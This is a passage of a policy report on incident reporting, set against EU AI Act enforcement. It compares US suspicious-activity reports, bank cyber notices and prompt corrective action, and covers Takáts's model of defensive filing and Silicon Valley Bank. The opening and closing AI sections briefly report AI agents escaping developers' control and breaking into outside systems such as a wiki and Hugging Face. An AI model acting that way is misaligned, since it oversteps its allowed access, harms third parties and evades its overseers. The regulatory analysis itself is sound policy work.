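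The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million. The Next Web notes that the Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures. A provider that answers vaguely therefore risks a fine even if the original incident broke no rule.

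The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the procedure for using these powers. It governs how providers give evaluators access to a model and how the Commission opens and closes proceedings that may lead to a fine. A provider can see the file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. These safeguards make a quick fine unlikely. OpenAI may also avoid a fine for a late report on Hugging Face, because the deadline passed eight days before the Commission's powers began. The Commission could more easily pursue a continuing failure to report.

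The act does not oblige the AI Office to investigate a report, and the office has modest capacity to do so. The Next Web reported that the enforcing unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the Commission's own count of more than 40 in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100. Even so, the Commission appears to have more specialists to read a report than Cal OES does, and it expects more from companies. Regnier said of the wiki filing that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and asked for precision about the measures a company intends to take.

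### The first requests for information

By 1 September, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to EFE. This was the first reported use of its powers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said some providers had not received requests because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

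The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins. On 9 October, its scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent binding requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relaying Euronews).

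The AI Office could demand information that the companies had chosen not to disclose at first, which is the clearest practical advantage of the European system over a duty to send one short form. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November, after two requests to each company. The Commission has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are fuller than the redacted messages that California's attorney general says he received from OpenAI.

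It is less clear that the notification duty led to the investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed the break-ins in July, and the Commission can request information without receiving an incident report. The duty would matter more for an incident that had not become public, but the AI Office treats reports as confidential. The public learned about the wiki report and the missing RubyGems report because a spokesperson answered journalists' questions.

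On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 separately requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development. The Commission would still have to deal with the research exemption in a case on that ground, but it would not need to prove that either company had failed to report an incident.

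## Suspicious activity reports: when banks report too much

Critics of the state AI laws mostly complain that the laws require too few reports. American bank regulation has had the opposite problem, too many reports, for more than twenty years. When a bank suspects certain crimes, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Banks and other financial companies now file nearly five million SARs a year. Regulators have long suspected that companies file many of them only to avoid being punished for failing to file one, a practice known as defensive filing.

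### From an alert to a filed report

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash at a bank on each of four days in early June. US banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. Splitting a larger sum to avoid that report, known as structuring, is illegal. On 8 June the bank's monitoring software flags the deposits. An analyst investigates and finds that the café normally deposits about $2,000 a week.

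The bank then has to decide whether to file. Under the current federal rule, which the government's online code of regulations prints as eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report transactions that add up to at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of three things:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise its origin;
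- the customer designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

The café's deposits total $38,000 and probably meet the second and third tests. The trigger is warning-based because nobody has to show that a crime took place or that anyone suffered a loss. The rule also applies when a bank has "reason to suspect", so a bank can't escape the duty by failing to draw an obvious conclusion. A bank that is unsure can file anyway, because the rule allows voluntary reports of transactions outside these limits.

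The bank must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that "may constitute a basis for filing", so the café report is due by 8 July. The word "may" makes it hard for the bank to argue that the period starts only when its lawyers reach a conclusion, an argument a developer could make under SB 53. If the bank did not know who was responsible, it could take up to 30 more days to find out. If the suspected laundering is still going on, the bank must also telephone the police or another law enforcement authority immediately.

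The café owner should never learn of the report. The rule forbids the bank and its staff to disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal its existence, even under subpoena in a private lawsuit. Officials may disclose one only as part of their duties. *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that banks had worried the rule stopped them from warning customers about fraud, and that regulators told them in September 2026 they could discuss the suspected fraud if they kept the report secret.

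The rule also protects the bank and its staff from liability to anyone for making the report. This protection covers only the act of reporting, so it would not excuse a bank that had helped launder the money. SB 53 contains no equivalent protection. The bank must keep its supporting documents for five years and give them to investigators who ask, so even a brief report can lead officials to the full records.

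### How many reports there are, and how many anyone uses

Companies filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in the 2022 fiscal year, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The 2025 total is about 13,000 a day. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed about 2.5 million of the 2023 reports, and money services businesses, such as money-transfer companies, filed nearly 1.5 million, Compliance Week reported. The ten largest filers sent about 45% of the 2024 reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). That is an average of more than 200,000 each.

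The number of these reports that help anybody is harder to establish. FinCEN counts searches of its database, but a search does not mean that somebody read a report, let alone acted on it. The database also holds the automatic reports of large cash transactions. Officials made more than 63.9 million searches in the 2025 fiscal year, but over 61 million came from agencies that have built the data into their own systems.

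FinCEN reproduces more informative figures from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In 2025, 11.7% of their new investigations began with a report from a financial institution or another filer, and 89.3% of those began with a SAR, so SARs started roughly one investigation in ten. But the investigators could link the main subject to at least one SAR in about 70% of all the cases they opened. SARs therefore give the IRS background on a known suspect much more often than they give it the first sign of a crime.

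FinCEN counts the year's SARs that named subjects of investigations in five Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) programmes, including financial crime, terrorism and public corruption. The counts add up to about 20,000, or 0.4% of all SARs filed that year, so the great majority of new reports concerned people not under investigation in those programmes. This share understates the reports' usefulness, because 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database and a report may become relevant years later.

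FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool. Of those who answered, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads, and 86% said they had used it to open an investigation or examination. FinCEN cautions that the response rate was below 80% and that it did not check whether respondents differed from nonrespondents. People who find the database useful may have been more willing to respond.

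### Why a higher fine can produce less information

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts modelled mathematically how banks decide what to report. He named over-reporting after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped listening because he raised too many false alarms. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor its customers' transfers and chooses which ones to report. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate. It fines the bank for any money laundering it finds that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

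Takáts's result depends on two further assumptions. First, the bank is never certain that a transfer is honest, so not filing always carries some risk. Second, a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows about a customer, so the government learns only whether the bank filed.

An invented example that uses his formulas shows how these incentives work. A bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering, and its monitoring classifies 90% of transfers correctly. The bank flags 90 of the criminal transfers and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 legitimate ones. Half of the 180 flagged transfers are therefore criminal, compared with 10 of the other 820. Monitoring costs the bank $18 per transfer, and each report costs $100 to prepare.

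Each of the 820 transfers that look innocent has a 10 in 820 chance of being criminal. If the government investigates 2% of unreported transfers, the bank has about a 1 in 4,100 chance of being fined for not reporting a given one. With a fine of $100,000, not reporting the transfer costs the bank about $24 on average, which is less than the $100 cost of a report. If the fine is more than $410,000, not reporting costs more than $100 on average, so the bank does better to report every transfer.

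| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Transfers investigated | Criminal transfers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under about $2,400 | Neither monitors nor reports | 0 | 164 | 16 |
| $20,000 to $410,000 | Monitors and reports what it flags | 180 | 164 | 74 |
| Over $410,000 | Monitors and reports everything | 1,000 | 164 | 16 |

The government investigates 164 transfers in each case. When the bank reports only the transfers it flags, investigators can concentrate on a group in which half are criminal, and they find 74 criminal transfers. When the bank reports all 1,000, investigators can't tell which ones it found suspicious, so they might as well choose at random. They find 16, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing, although the bank has spent $100,000 on paperwork.

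For fines between $2,400 and $20,000, the example has no stable outcome. If the bank files nothing, the government checks unreported transfers more often, and the fine is large enough to make the bank start monitoring. But once useful reports arrive, investigators turn to those and neglect the unreported transfers, so the bank can save money by stopping monitoring again.

Takáts concludes from this that the fine should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, which by itself makes the bank more likely to be fined for failing to report a case. In the example, if investigators checked 2.4% of unreported transfers instead of 2%, the bank would start reporting every transfer once the fine reached about $342,000. A legislature that responds to a new danger by raising both the fine and the investigators' budget could therefore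 lose information.

He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report. A $100 fee would double the cost of reporting in the example, and the bank would not report everything until the fine passed $820,000. The smallest fine that keeps it monitoring would rise only from $20,000 to $30,000, so a wider range of fines would work. To avoid burdening the industry, the government could return the fees to banks as a group. His other suggestions are lower fines and a period free of fines for banks that report well.

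### How well the evidence supports the model

Takáts compared the model with US figures from 1996, when SARs began, to 2004. Total money-laundering fines and restitution increased sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's own fines for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year on average from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant.

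This pattern fits the model but does not establish that defensive filing caused the fall in prosecutions. The decline began before Congress strengthened the rules after the September 2001 attacks, and before FinCEN levied its first fines, in 2002. The figures also include only cases where money laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out any in which a SAR helped convict someone of a more serious crime. After 2001, investigators may also have had other priorities.

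Takáts also quotes FinCEN, which gives more direct evidence of what banks were doing. In 2005 the bureau wrote that financial institutions were becoming convinced that the way to avoid scrutiny was to file more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious", and it feared that law enforcement would suffer if this continued. Until then, total filings had stayed below about 700,000 a year, roughly a seventh of today's number.

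A later study from Italy better tests whether pressure on banks ruins the quality of their reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses detailed data on each bank's on-site inspections and the quantity and quality of its reports before and after. It compares the change at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences, so that a nationwide trend does not distort the result. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

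The Italian result contradicts the fear that any extra pressure produces only useless reports. It is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that pressure improves reporting up to a point that the Italian banks may not have reached. Inspections also differ from the fines in the model, which assumes that a bank is fined only for the cases it missed and that nobody can reconstruct afterwards what it knew. An inspector who visits a bank can examine its monitoring and see whether it had good reasons for its reports.

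An AI developer has more reason than a bank to limit its reports, because a bank usually reports on its customers, while a developer reports its own failures and may give a regulator or a plaintiff evidence against it. That risk discourages reporting, much as the fee that Takáts proposes would. Developers could still file defensively where the fine for not reporting is large and the threshold is vague, as under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's report to the Commission about the German wiki, which it may not have been obliged to file, could be an early example. But very few companies have to report, so an agency could read every short form they sent even if they reported dozens of doubtful events a year.

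### Failures before the report

The café example assumed that the bank's software was monitoring the account. If a bank leaves a type of payment out of its monitoring, nobody receives an alert, investigates or decides whether to file. The bank may then break the reporting rule thousands of times without any employee choosing to conceal a crime. The model includes this danger too, since a bank that does not monitor has nothing to report.

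Regulators therefore supervise the monitoring as well as the reports. Federal law requires each bank to run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a responsible officer. According to Takáts, authorities formally fine a bank for lacking procedures to detect and report suspicious activity, but in practice they judge those procedures by whether the bank caught the transactions that look suspicious in hindsight. This gives banks a reason both to improve their monitoring and to report more than they need to.

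Penalties have become much larger since his study. On 10 October 2024 FinCEN penalised TD Bank under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks both to report suspicious activity and to run a monitoring programme. Its other penalties that fiscal year were against the cash-transport company Brink's and a California casino, and FinCEN says the three totalled more than $1.3 billion.

Missing controls are hard to detect from outside, because a bank that files too few reports looks much like one with honest customers. Employees are one source of information. FinCEN evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals under its whistleblower programme in the 2025 fiscal year and has proposed a rule that would fully implement the programme's financial rewards.

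SB 53 has no comparable monitoring requirement. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, which would bring the law closer to the banking model.

### Attempts to reduce low-value filing

In October 2025 FinCEN and four other regulators published answers to common questions about SARs. A Treasury official quoted in the announcement said the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity" (FinCEN, 2025). The regulators did not change the law, but explained that it did not require several common practices, which banks could still continue.

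One of these was reporting customers only because their cash transactions came close to $10,000. FinCEN (2025) explained that the bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the cash report. The bank would still have reason to report the café, because its deposits were far above normal, but it might not have reason to report a shop that regularly takes in $9,500 a day.

Banks also routinely reviewed customers after each suspicious activity report (SAR). In October 2000, FinCEN suggested as a rule of thumb that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, according to FinCEN, people came to read this as a requirement to review the customer separately after every SAR. Regulators took 25 years to correct the misunderstanding, and during that time a single suspicious account could generate one report after another. Banks that still want to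 follow the 90-day practice can file their first report on day 30, watch the account until day 120 and file again by day 150. Other banks can rely on their ordinary monitoring.

FinCEN also confirmed that a bank does not have to record why it decided against filing a report, and that a short statement is usually enough if it chooses to do so. This saves work on alerts that do not lead to a report, but it leaves examiners with less to check, which matters if the bank's judgment is in doubt.

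In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader change to banks' monitoring programmes, which would let banks move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, its regulator could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first, according to FinCEN's summary (2026). FinCEN also accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* explains.

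This is close to Takáts's advice, because a bank that expects no punishment for an occasional miss has less reason to report everything. But a bank might design a good programme on paper and then neglect it, knowing that regulators would penalise only serious failures. The effect would depend largely on how regulators interpreted "most serious".

The proposal would not change the SAR rules themselves, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) still described it as a proposed rule in late November. The filing figures cannot yet show whether any of these efforts has worked, because the latest cover a fiscal year that ended just before the October 2025 answers appeared.

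Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that his department was also working on higher dollar thresholds for SARs and cash reports, and on giving banks credit for having known a customer for a long time (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). The chairman of the committee questioning him complained that the thresholds were decades old and that a Treasury report on updating them was five years late. A higher threshold would cut the number of reports, but the size of a payment is a poor guide to the harm it finances. The terrorists behind the September 2001 attacks transferred about half a million dollars, far less than the billions in Takáts's examples of ordinary laundering.

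### The case for reports that nobody reads at first

Defenders of the system can reply that a report may become useful long after a bank files it. One bank sees only its own part of a customer's affairs, and a deposit that seems trivial may connect two suspects in an investigation three years later. The IRS figures support this, since investigators find earlier reports on most of their subjects, though few cases start from one. In 2025, agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's annual awards. According to FinCEN, investigators in those cases had reviewed 16,172 reports, including cash reports, from 1,414 institutions, and the cases produced 96 convictions. These are the agencies' best cases, so they don't show how useful the reports usually are.

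Takáts assumes that investigators see only whether a bank filed, so each needless report makes the others less informative. That assumption holds less well when investigators already have a name, because they can search for it, ignore millions of irrelevant reports, and read the bank's written account of what it saw. Excess reports do more harm when officials are looking for new suspects and must decide which of the day's 13,000 filings to open.

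A second reply is that the duty to report forces banks to build monitoring, which they can use to refuse a customer or close an account even if nobody reads the report. This is plausible, and Takáts's model also implies that banks would not pay for monitoring if they faced no penalty. But the figures on searches and convictions do not measure how much monitoring reduces crime, and a duty to monitor could bring the same benefit with fewer reports.

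Large numbers of reports can also reveal patterns. FinCEN uses them to publish analyses of threats such as fentanyl trafficking and Chinese money-laundering networks, which banks can then use to adjust their monitoring. But collecting so many reports can harm innocent people, who may be named in them without ever finding out. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering.

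An archive of minor AI incidents could help in similar ways if it recorded enough detail. An official investigating the Hugging Face attack would have wanted to search for earlier escapes involving the same model or the same type of test. California's form does not require the developer to name the model or explain the cause, so even a complete set of reports might not allow that search.

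## Bank cyber incidents and capital shortfalls: notice with and without required action

Besides reporting suspicious customers, US banks must tell regulators about their own problems, as AI developers must. Since 2022 a bank has had to notify its regulator of a serious computer failure or cyberattack within 36 hours, and the regulator then decides what to do, if anything. A much older rule, prompt corrective action, leaves the regulator less choice. If a bank's reported capital falls below set levels, both the bank and the regulator must take specified steps, the last of which is normally closing the bank.

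### The 36-hour rule

Every insured US bank has one of three federal regulators: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve Board or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The agencies jointly issued the 36-hour rule, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), and banks had to comply from May 2022. Before this rule, no general federal requirement made banks tell these agencies promptly about a computer-security incident, according to the FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021).

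A reportable event must actually harm a computer system or the information in it. It must also have materially disrupted or degraded at least one of the following, or be reasonably likely to do so:

- the bank's ability to carry out its ordinary operations or serve a material portion of its customers;
- a line of business whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or value;
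- operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States.

This trigger requires actual harm to a system, but a bank must report before its customers are affected if a serious disruption is reasonably likely. A near miss counts only if it damaged a system or its data. The cause doesn't matter, so a failed software upgrade that locks customers out can require a notice just as an attack can. The theft of customer records may fall outside the rule if it disrupts nothing, much as the theft of model weights falls outside SB 53. The bank agencies' separate guidance on stolen customer information covers some of those cases.

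Suppose criminals encrypt a bank's main account system late on a Friday. Staff notice at 9 a.m. on Saturday, and by 3 p.m. they have confirmed that the backup is encrypted too and that branches can't open normally on Monday. If the bank determines then that the event qualifies, its notice is due by 3 a.m. on Monday.

The 36 hours start when the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred, and the agencies expect a bank to take "a reasonable amount of time" to decide. The agencies first proposed starting the clock when the bank believed in good faith that an incident had occurred. Some commenters liked the flexibility of that test, but others called it too subjective, and the agencies dropped it. Under the test that replaced it, a bank can delay its deadline by delaying its determination, a weakness that New York's AI law tries to avoid with its reasonable-belief test.

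The bank can give notice by telephone or email. It has to say only that a notifiable incident has occurred, though the agencies expect it to share whatever general information it has at the time. They do not require a set form, an analysis of the cause or a final report.

Several commenters asked for a deadline of 48 or 72 hours, and one wanted at least five business days for banks with less than $20 billion in assets. The agencies kept the 36-hour deadline because the notice requires no assessment. The same reasoning would support a shorter deadline for California's four-item form.

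Banks often depend on other companies' computers, so the rule also covers service providers. A provider must tell each affected bank as soon as possible after determining that it has had an incident likely to materially disrupt its services for four or more hours. The bank then decides whether it must notify its own regulator.

### What the regulator does with the notice

The agencies wanted early warning. A notice from one bank may help them find out whether others have the same problem, so they can alert the rest of the industry. They can also help the bank get technical assistance through the Treasury, or prepare in case frightened customers withdraw their money. The rule doesn't require them to do any of this. One commenter asked them to set out the procedures they would follow after receiving a notice, but the final rule contains none.

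WatersTechnology's *US banks harbor concerns over agencies' cyber risk rule* quotes a bank's security chief who objected to the lack of a template because "people can give the least amount of data possible". A bank regulator already knows the bank and can ask for more, so a sparse notice is a less serious defect than it would be if the regulator had nothing else. At the end of September 2025 the OCC had about 2,071 examiners for 1,010 institutions, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). It assesses each bank's information technology during an examination cycle of 12 to 18 months, can demand corrective action and can issue public cease-and-desist orders. A two-line email to such an agency may lead to more action than a detailed report to Cal OES, which lacks comparable powers.

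It is hard to tell how much difference the rule has made. The agencies thought it "largely formalizes" existing practice, because many banks already reported serious incidents to their supervisors. If they were right, the rule mattered mainly for the few banks that would have delayed or kept quiet. The agencies predicted about 150 notices a year from roughly 5,000 banks and savings institutions, far fewer than the millions of suspicious activity reports. They put the cost of each notice at no more than $600, even with staff time valued at $200 an hour, or about $90,000 a year in total.

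That prediction can't measure compliance, because the agencies derived it from supervisory records and a subset of suspicious activity reports, and accepted that it might be too high or too low. Notices are also subject to confidentiality rules. Even a published count would not show whether banks were reporting sooner than before, or whether a warning had stopped an attack from spreading.

The agencies have tried to avoid one cause of defensive silence by saying they generally don't expect to penalise a bank that reports an event by mistake, and by encouraging a bank in doubt to call. Takáts's model suggests this approach would produce needless reports, but a regulator could receive several times the predicted 150 reports and still read them all.

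The OCC's report of June 2026 describes the 36-hour rule in its original form, and the FDIC's paperwork filing *Computer Security Incident Notification* asks to extend the requirement without change. Banks' main complaint now is duplication. MLex's *US GAO says multiple sectors subject to potentially duplicative cybersecurity rules* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 80 of 117 federal cybersecurity regulations contained the same kind of reporting requirement as another regulation. *GAO report flags 15 duplicative cyber incident regulations for banks* (2026), in the trade magazine Independent Banker, counts 15 such requirements for cyber incidents at banks, and a further rule for critical infrastructure is pending.

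Participants in a GAO discussion with industry complained that agencies set different deadlines and thresholds and require different levels of detail. An AI developer that reports an escaped agent to California, New York, Illinois and the EU could make the same complaint.

### Capital categories and compulsory steps

While drafting the 36-hour rule, the agencies declined a suggestion to define reportable events partly by the categories of prompt corrective action. They preferred definitions close to those already common in cybersecurity. The suggestion would have tied the notice to a system in which a regulator has to act.

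A bank's capital is roughly the value of its assets minus what it owes. A bank with $1 billion in loans and other assets and $930 million in deposits and other debts has $70 million in capital. Its owners bear the first $70 million of losses. Further losses fall on depositors and the Deposit Insurance Fund, which the FDIC uses to repay insured depositors when a bank fails.

During the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many took larger risks, and the eventual cost grew. Congress responded with the FDIC Improvement Act of 1991. Under the resulting provision, *12 USC 1831o*, regulators "shall" take prompt corrective action to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund".

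The law sorts banks into five capital categories. Regulators use several ratios, some of which weight assets by risk, and a bank generally belongs in the lowest category that any ratio indicates. The simplest ratio is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's core capital with its total assets.

| Category | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | Ordinary supervision |
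| Adequately capitalised | 4% to under 5% | The bank needs FDIC permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 3% to under 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth and get approval to expand; the regulator must monitor it closely |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 3% | The regulator must also take at least one stronger measure, such as requiring the bank to sell shares, limiting the interest it pays or replacing managers |
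| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The regulator must normally place the bank in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

In a receivership, the FDIC takes over a failed bank, pays insured depositors or moves their accounts to another bank, and sells what is left. A conservator instead runs the bank while the authorities decide its future. A similar law in the U.S. Code sets the same 90-day limit for credit unions.

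A bank reports its capital every quarter in a standard financial statement, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If an event between reports would move the bank into a lower capital category, it must tell its regulator in writing within 15 days. The bank calculates a ratio that determines its category, so neither duty requires its lawyers to decide whether danger has "materially" increased. Regulators can also treat a bank as one category lower if they find its practices or condition unsafe.

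### One bank's decline

In this example, property developers stop repaying their loans to the bank with $1 billion in assets and $70 million in capital. To keep the arithmetic simple, the bank's assets shrink only by the amount of its losses, and its leverage ratio is always its weakest capital ratio.

| End of quarter | Loss in the quarter | Capital | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | None | $70 million | 7.0% | Well capitalised |
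| March | $25 million | $45 million | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| June | $10 million | $35 million | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| September | $10 million | $25 million | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| December | $8 million | $17 million | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalised |

After the March figures, the bank can no longer freely attract brokered deposits, which weak banks often use to grow quickly. The June figures have wider effects, including a requirement to submit a plan for restoring its capital. The bank's report is due on 30 July, and the plan is due 45 days later, on 13 September. The regulator generally has 60 days, until 12 November, to accept or reject the plan. By then, the September figures have already put the bank in a lower category, and the plan may be out of date.

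The regulator must now impose at least one stronger measure. It might order the bank to raise money from investors, or to find a buyer if nobody will invest. It may dismiss directors or senior officers, and the bank can't pay senior officers bonuses without the regulator's approval. In this example these measures fail, and the next report, due on 30 January, shows capital of 1.8%. If that date starts the 90 days, the regulator has until 30 April to close the bank.

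The regulator can take a different course if the FDIC agrees and they document why it would better protect the fund, but they must reconsider that choice every 90 days. If the bank's capital is still critically low on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets strict conditions. One condition is that the regulator and the FDIC's head certify that the bank is viable.

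Even if everybody meets these deadlines, the fund can lose money. The bank closes with $17 million in book capital. If buyers then pay $60 million less than book value for its loans, the shortfall is $43 million, and the fund may have to cover much of it.

### Did banks and regulators act sooner?

In *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (2001), Aggarwal and Jacques found that American banks raised their capital ratios in the first years after the reform without taking offsetting credit risks. The threat of compulsory restrictions seems to have led managers to act before regulators had to impose any. But the economy was recovering in those years and banks were also adapting to new international capital standards, so the effect of prompt corrective action is hard to isolate.

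*The Implementation of Prompt Corrective Action* (Jones and King, 1995) applied the new risk-based capital thresholds to banks from the second half of the 1980s. It found that most of those in serious danger of insolvency would not have counted as undercapitalised, so the law would have required no action against them.

The financial crisis of 2008 tested this prediction. CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* explains that Congress ordered the GAO to examine how regulators had used prompt corrective action, how it had affected the insurance fund and how to improve it. The GAO concluded in 2011 that the system had not prevented widespread losses. Every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action cost the fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from banks that failed without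 going through it.

That comparison is damaging but not decisive, because the two groups of banks may have differed in other ways. It also covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any bank that raised money from investors to stay out of a lower category, which would count as a success for the law.

The 1991 reform requires inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to investigate when a bank's failure causes a large loss to the fund. Their reviews after 2008 repeatedly described banks that had grown fast, concentrated their lending in property development and relied on unstable funding. Examiners had often noticed these risks while the banks were still profitable but had not forced them to change. In a joint evaluation in 2011, the inspectors general of the Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve found that regulators had generally applied the capital provisions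 as the law required, but by the time regulators did so, it was too late to rescue most of the banks.

Capital is a late sign of trouble because a bank records many losses long after the bad decisions that cause them. A risky loan can bring in fees and interest for years, and those profits make the bank look stronger. The GAO found that declining asset quality, weak liquidity and heavy concentration in one kind of lending gave earlier warnings. It recommended that regulators consider triggers based on such indicators, which would require forceful action before a bank's capital fell.

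Managers also influence the ratio, because they estimate how many of the bank's loans will go unpaid. They have an incentive to be optimistic if a lower ratio would bring restrictions. If the hypothetical bank had put off recognising $10 million of its March losses, it would have reported a ratio of 5.6% instead of 4.6% and remained well capitalised. Congress anticipated this problem, and the U.S. Code calls for accounting principles that accurately reflect banks' capital and facilitate prompt corrective action. Examiners can also make a bank revise its estimates, but they have to find the weak loans first.

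In *When Time Is Not on Our Side* (2017), Cole and White estimated how much the fund could have saved if regulators had closed failed banks when realistic loan values first showed them to be insolvent. Their highest estimate was $18.5 billion, about 37% of what the FDIC expected the closures to cost. The result is strong evidence that relying on the book value of capital let many banks stay open too long, although regulators lacked hindsight and some banks that looked insolvent by this method may have recovered.

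Defenders of the law point to the 1980s, when insolvent institutions could stay open for years because closing one meant admitting a failure and angering its owners and their political allies. A 90-day limit protects the regulator from that pressure and makes delay harder to justify. Regulators also told the GAO that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. This defence is partly persuasive, because the law can shorten the wait after a bank reports very low capital, even though it does little about the time before that. Choosing the indicator is a separate problem from requiring regulators to act on it.

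AI regulators would have even more trouble choosing an indicator. A law could require a developer to suspend testing and undergo an agency inspection after three confirmed escapes in a quarter. But a company with poor monitoring would report fewer escapes and could keep testing, while a careful one would have to stop. A rule tied to a single observable event, such as an agent entering another company's systems, would reduce this problem because the victim might also report the event.

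### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 without first falling into the lower capital categories. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rose sharply in 2022, the bonds' market value fell. By the end of the year, the bank had about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion. The rules let it leave those losses out of its regulatory capital, so it still counted as well capitalised.

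Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about many of its weaknesses before it failed. In *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had criticised its governance and its management of liquidity and interest-rate risk. In August 2022 they began preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix some of these weaknesses, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later.

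On 9 March depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for about $100 billion more the next day. California's bank regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC first estimated the cost to the insurance fund at about $20 billion.

Barr accepted that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and found that they had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did identify. A further notice to the Federal Reserve would probably have changed little, since nothing obliged supervisors to act on the warnings they already had. The law that would have obliged them to act depended on a measure of capital that left out the bank's main losses. The 90-day limit would not have helped either, because the bank collapsed in two days.

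In March 2024 the GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring triggers that don't depend on capital. One such trigger could require stronger measures once a serious finding had stayed open for a set time. Silicon Valley Bank would probably have set off such a trigger in 2022. But examiners decide what counts as a serious finding, and they might hesitate to record one if doing so would force them to punish the bank.

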